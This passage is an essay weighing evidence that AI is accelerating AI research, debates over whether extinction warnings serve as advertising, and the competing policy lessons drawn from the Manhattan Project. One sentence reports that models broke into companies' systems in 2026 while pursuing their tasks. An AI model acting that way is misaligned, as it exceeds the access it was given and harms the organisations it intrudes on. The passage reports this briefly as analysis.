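In 2023 the technologist's claim was mostly a forecast. The best evidence on it now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

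METR's estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the only public basis for it is a single index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

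Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the same organisation but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better methods and bigger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To go from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, better methods must contribute three units instead of one. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. If so, output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Her own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries are made first.

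Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their own work about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because experienced programmers in an early 2025 METR study believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them 19 percent slower. Cotra's figure also depends on her model of research, and she says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

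Even on the low estimates, models were helping people to build better models, which could then help with the next round. A hydrogen bomb doesn't do this, so the technologist was right about the difference, but whether *k* is above one is unsettled. Lorica reports that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is very alarmed too, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck. He also notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

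### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics who saw ChatGPT as only a word calculator had to explain why the people selling it talked about extinction. Their usual explanation was that talk of danger makes the product seem powerful. Vice wrote that it would be "very good for the CEOs" if investors and generals came to see AI as similar to nuclear weapons. Brian Merchant made the argument in a Los Angeles Times column quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. He wrote that a company needn't worry about frightening customers when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

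Many people who make this objection borrow Vinsel's word "criti-hype". The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the passage in which he coined it to criticize journalists and academics who "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". Some of the academics won grants for doing so. Vinsel was describing critics who inflate other people's claims rather than sellers who frighten people about their own products.

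Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) extends the term to cover the sellers. It responds to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at the company, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Seymour accepts that both men believe what they say, but argues that the belief is useful. If AI might kill everyone, then conscientious people had better build it before unscrupulous people do, and a machine that powerful is worth a huge share of society's money. Because his argument is about the effect of the warnings, evidence that they are sincere can't refute it.

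Seymour also thinks the supposed danger rests on a confusion. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who fear it mistake a regular pattern in its output for an inner purpose that could cause things to happen. But a thermostat controls a room's temperature without wanting anything. The models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 pursued their tasks persistently, and it made no difference to the companies whether the models really wanted anything.

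The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to the cruder version of the theory, in which the industry spreads fear on purpose. In 2024 he pointed out that most of the largest technology companies were playing down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had probably gained more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, these men would have had reason to encourage it. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he played the danger down as the company grew.

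Matthews had made a similar point to Marketplace a year earlier. He had heard people compare the warnings to a man's boast that his hot rod was too fast and dangerous for you. But several leading figures had been writing about rogue AI for years before they had anything to sell, and he found it "a little far-fetched" that they had been preparing a marketing campaign since they were students. He was quite open to the idea that they were mistaken.

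Lovely's evidence is weaker against a narrower version of the theory, that talk of danger helped attract early donors. Meta and Amazon were already rich and had little need to sound important. OpenAI in 2015 had no product and needed money and staff, and fear of what a rival such as DeepMind might build was part of the case for founding it. That fear may well have attracted donors then, even if it wasn't what customers were paying for by 2024. The field's name has a similar history. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

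By the autumn of 2026 the warnings had reached many more people, and writers disagreed about whether they helped AI companies. Merchant thought the extinction story left OpenAI and Anthropic "poised for maximal profit", and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agreed that it could still sell the technology. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argued that it had backfired, and that founders who had spent years predicting disaster now seemed baffled when people believed them. Writers on the left disagreed too. Two days before Seymour's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, which companies don't usually want their marketing to encourage.

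It is harder to show that the warnings have cost the companies money. AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, the day the assessment of Anthropic came out, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent. But Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. It did not list fear of extinction as a cause. At most, this shows that news of a powerful and alarming technology doesn't reliably raise its makers' share prices.

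Anthropic's own disclosures can be read as supporting or weakening this objection. That same week, the company stated in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Five days after the assessment, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. An investor could easily take that as good news, although the law also obliges companies to disclose serious risks. But in August, when exaggeration would have been just as useful, Anthropic had made more modest claims about its models than its outside reviewers did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the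 early warning threshold.

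## What the Manhattan Project comparison is used to argue for

People have used the history of the bomb to argue that the United States should build AI faster, that an international agency should control it, that its makers should hold back, and that the government should have final authority over private companies. These conclusions can't all follow from the same history. Each depends on a further assumption, usually about what rivals will do or who deserves trust, and the history of the bomb supports that assumption less than the speaker suggests.

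### Building faster

Karp (2023) makes the fullest case for speed. He credits Oppenheimer with a "bias toward action and inquiry", cites the "technically sweet" line as an example, and says the country must now choose between reining in the most advanced AI and allowing "more unfettered experimentation". To show how fast the models are improving, he describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Earlier models had failed, but GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on them.

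Karp grants that fears about AI are "not unjustified", and he wants guardrails on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to electrical grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he rejects a halt, because "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". On weapons, he draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy and wrote that the power to hurt is bargaining power. Karp concludes that a country without the best military software will negotiate from weakness.

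Karp objects that many Silicon Valley engineers will write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. Google employees protested a Defense Department contract in 2018, and the company decided not to renew it. Microsoft employees objected to an Army contract the next year. Karp thinks these engineers owe a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible, and he calls for "a more intimate collaboration between the state and the technology sector".

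Karp acknowledges that Palantir sells that collaboration. Its customers use the software for target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance. He describes the company as fortunate that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". The disclosure is to his credit, but a sceptical reader would want him to prove that the interests are aligned.

The argument rests on the claim that rivals will go ahead whatever the United States does. The Oppenheimer comparison adds very little to that claim, and the history of the bomb offers evidence both for and against it. Karp ends with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which warned of a German bomb that was never built. A writer in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, uses this history to attack "the illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals". The hydrogen bomb is a better example for Karp. The Soviet physicist Andrei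 Sakharov was working on one by 1948, more than a year before Truman ordered the American programme to go ahead, and he later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

### An atomic agency for AI

Two months before Karp's article, Altman and two of his co-founders used the nuclear parallel to argue for control of AI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. The agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could also require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they released their systems. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

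They also suggested that governments could set up a joint project for many of the leading developers, or that developers could agree to cap how much their systems improve each year. The joint project is closer than the inspectorate to what Oppenheimer wanted. In 1946 he was the main influence on a State Department report that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous atomic work itself. The United States took a modified version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a much weaker body that inspects nuclear facilities owned by others.

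Kim and Lesher think OpenAI's actual goal in advocating the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model is a monopoly. The agency polices the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to go without them and accept inspections. Critics have long complained that this entrenched the United States and Russia as nuclear superpowers. Kim and Lesher write that in business "the equivalent of a superpower is a monopoly".

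They offer no evidence about the goal, and OpenAI's text describes nearly the opposite of the treaty, since inspectors would visit the strongest developers and leave the weakest alone. A milder form of the objection still holds, because a young company trying to catch up would have to cross the threshold, and the audits would then cost it a larger share of its income than they would cost OpenAI. Whether the rules protected the leaders would depend on how governments wrote them, and governments have not set up the agency.

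The proposal also assumes that inspectors would have something to count. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) partly agree, because making bomb fuel takes centrifuges or reprocessing plants, training a leading model takes specialised chips, and few countries have enough of either. But they think the important similarities end there. Inspectors can look for the steps that bomb-makers need and power reactors don't, whereas AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful uses. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border in secret, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Governments built the bomb, but they produced only two of the notable AI models of 2023, while companies produced 51.

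Klyman and Piliero would therefore regulate conduct more than possession. One of their precedents is the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but American officials were saying by 2018 that China had broken it. They also use a nuclear precedent to suggest that AI developers could share safety methods with rivals. The United States told the Soviet Union about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon, because each side was safer if the other had them too.

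The atomic agency has not always managed to do its own job, either. Quartz pointed out when OpenAI made its proposal that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that in 2019 the agency's head said budget cuts were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

### Holding back

In a July 2023 Scientific American article, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Americans to heed Oppenheimer's warning. He wrote that Oppenheimer had wanted the United States to control the bomb jointly with even its worst enemies, but that the country "fired the starting gun" for an arms race instead. Uranium mining and atmospheric tests then caused cancers among Navajo, Marshallese and New Mexican communities. Markey argued that Congress should regulate AI before a similar race begins, and he promoted three of his own bills, which covered children's privacy online, algorithms,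 and preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons.

This assumes that the United States could have prevented the nuclear race by its own restraint. Sakharov's account of the hydrogen bomb suggests that it could not have, and the 1946 plan shows that Washington did try a version of what Oppenheimer recommended. Markey's point about the cancers is stronger, because the race caused them regardless of who started it.

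To describe the danger of AI itself, Markey compares it to an assault weapon rather than the bomb, something that lets "one rogue person" do enormous harm. He mentions a model that designed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Oppenheimer faced a different problem. Only governments could build atomic bombs, so an agreement among governments might have been enough to control them, but it would do much less to stop a person with a laptop.

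In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, July 2023), John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, focuses on his university's wartime scientists rather than on Oppenheimer. He draws three lessons from its Metallurgical Laboratory, where physicists produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942: nobody can take back a discovery, people can regulate its effects, and civilians should decide publicly how to do so. The scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and helped win the 1946 law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. They failed to stop the arms race or to persuade the government to show Japan the bomb's power before using it on a city.

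Hansen compares the secrecy of today's companies to the Army's, and objects that both keep the public out of decisions it has a right to make. He also thinks private ownership obstructs the free flow of knowledge. The first objection applies quite well to AI, but the second applies badly, because publishing the theory of fission did not give anyone uranium, while publishing a model gives people the model itself.

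Hansen calls the Einstein letter "the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility", and Karp treats it as a model of "quick action". Both descriptions are fair, which is awkward for anyone who wants the atomic scientists to stand simply for restraint, because their first responsible act was to ask for the work to speed up. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (4 December 2026) still treats the Manhattan Project as a lesson that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a moral and political responsibility to match.

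### Putting the government in charge

The Manhattan Project has become a slogan in the US government. A congressional commission on China used it most literally in 2024, when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. He mainly announced that his department would promote nuclear power there, largely to supply AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* reports that he joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at a session for more than 1,000 government scientists and OpenAI employees.

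The department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". *Which Way to Armageddon?*, an Angry Planet newsletter article on nuclear weapons and AI, quotes the post and notes that the columnist Thomas Friedman used the same metaphor to argue that the United States and China should regulate AI together.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, which the order describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). After a year it consisted of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Manhattan Project had one commander and one product, and the government owned the factories. Genesis looks much more like a large research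 grant programme, and the most powerful AI models still belong to private companies.

The slogan implies a race with a finish line. The bomb project had one, since a device either explodes or doesn't, but Wright doesn't say what would count as winning at AI, which makes the slogan adaptable. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, had warned that the Manhattan Project model "breaks down rather quickly" for AI, though he thought its surviving institutions could be useful. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) presents talent and steady research funding as the project's real lessons and argues that China is the country applying them.

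A stronger argument for government authority came from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had published Andreessen's attack on AI doomers. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons. In 1945 he calls President Truman to say that he has two atomic bombs but won't let Truman drop them on Japanese cities. He offers Truman either a public demonstration over an empty area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal and can turn the switch off.

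Torenberg's target is Anthropic, which had refused to permit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and was in a dispute with the government over their military use. He uses Amodei's view of AI against him. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, Torenberg argues, then a private company already has one, and anyone who objects to the government taking control must explain who deserves that power more. An executive who compares his product to the bomb may mean to show that he takes the danger seriously, but he also gives the state a reason to take control of the product.

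Torenberg's conclusion follows only if the weapon already exists and the only question left is who owns it. He accepts this premise, writing that the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons". But companies are still building stronger models, so whether to build the next one is still a choice. He also leaves out the ordinary remedy, which is for Congress to decide what the military may do with AI, so that neither a chief executive nor a president decides alone.

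His parable also misrepresents Oppenheimer's position. In June 1945, a group of the Chicago scientists Hansen admires asked for a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place. Oppenheimer sat on the panel that advised against it because its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

### The bomb as a private business

Six months after Torenberg's essay, Galloway (2026) made almost the same joke in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, but used it to argue for regulation. He asked whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and start selling nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Galloway objects that the private Oppenheimer sells to everyone, whereas Torenberg had complained that he won't sell. Galloway was writing in the uproar after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In his view, a few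 people were collecting the profits of AI while the public carried the risk.

Historically, the answer to Galloway's question is no. A 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on bomb material, and even during the war, DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But his joke depends on Procter & Gamble having no decent use for a bomb, and the company has plenty of uses for AI. He also describes a model that helps doctors at the Cleveland Clinic detect sepsis and has helped cut sepsis deaths there by 41 percent. The analogy would support a ban on private sales of AI, which is more than he asks for. Such a ban is obviously right for bombs, but for AI it would lead to deaths that models like this one help prevent.

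In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to going further than regulation, to partial government ownership of AI companies.

The historian Adam Tooze distinguishes public from private more sharply than Galloway does, and gives up the analogy for that reason. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" have little in common with an industry that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. If that is right, the risk of a crash would make AI harder to stop than the bomb, even without competition from foreign rivals.

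Tooze also thinks the comparison is secretly comforting, because people who use it know how the story ended and talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. That is a fair description of Wright's slogan, with its promise of victory, but not of Markey, who dwells on the victims, or of the executives who list AI alongside nuclear war as something that could kill us.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent. The head of a leading AI company can similarly decide to release a model that may harm millions, though the harm would come later and through other people's misuse. Some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's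 power to strike first.

Company heads answer to boards, a check that a president ordering a launch doesn't face. That check may be weak, since Altman was back within five days when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Gibbons wants time for the government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the commission on China used the same history to argue for.

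Mallory Stewart, assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, doubts that AI can be regulated like nuclear weapons. She told Angry Planet that nuclear weapons are "not an evolving risk" in the way AI is, because their underlying capacity stays the same. Rules for nuclear weapons can last decades, but AI rules that name a threshold, as OpenAI's proposal does, would need constant revision.

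### Whether it crowds out other worries

Some critics fear that talk of AI as the new bomb draws attention away from other dangers, including nuclear weapons. In July 2023 a contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a podcast in which four New York Times journalists discussed Nolan's film. They had a lively conversation about Oppenheimer, the politics of the 1940s and the dangers of AI, but spent little time on nuclear weapons, as if these were "almost an old-fashioned threat". The contributor contrasted this with the serious panel discussion of nuclear weapons, with Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan among the speakers, that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. One podcast is weak evidence, and Nolan's film may have increased public interest in nuclear weapons more than the AI talk reduced it. The contributor agreed that the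 film had started conversations about nuclear weapons all over the country, but expected them to fade within weeks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related fear, that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2024 they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real ones in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much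 it would matter.

Reading the extinction items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably make them less worried about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where the extinction items lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (P = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment found no such effect.

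This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but it is not direct evidence about the Oppenheimer comparison. Hoes and Gilardi tested news about AI's risks, not whether likening an executive to Oppenheimer makes people trust him more or think less about nuclear weapons. Their participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas editors and senators have limited space and time and have to choose which dangers to address. The comparison could distract them without the effect showing up in a survey.

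Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings had not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their study predates the panic of September 2026, but older concerns were still on the ballot that year, when Galloway counted at least 16 local measures on data centres in seven states. Campaigners had presumably started on most of these measures before the panic, so they are weak evidence about the panic's effects.
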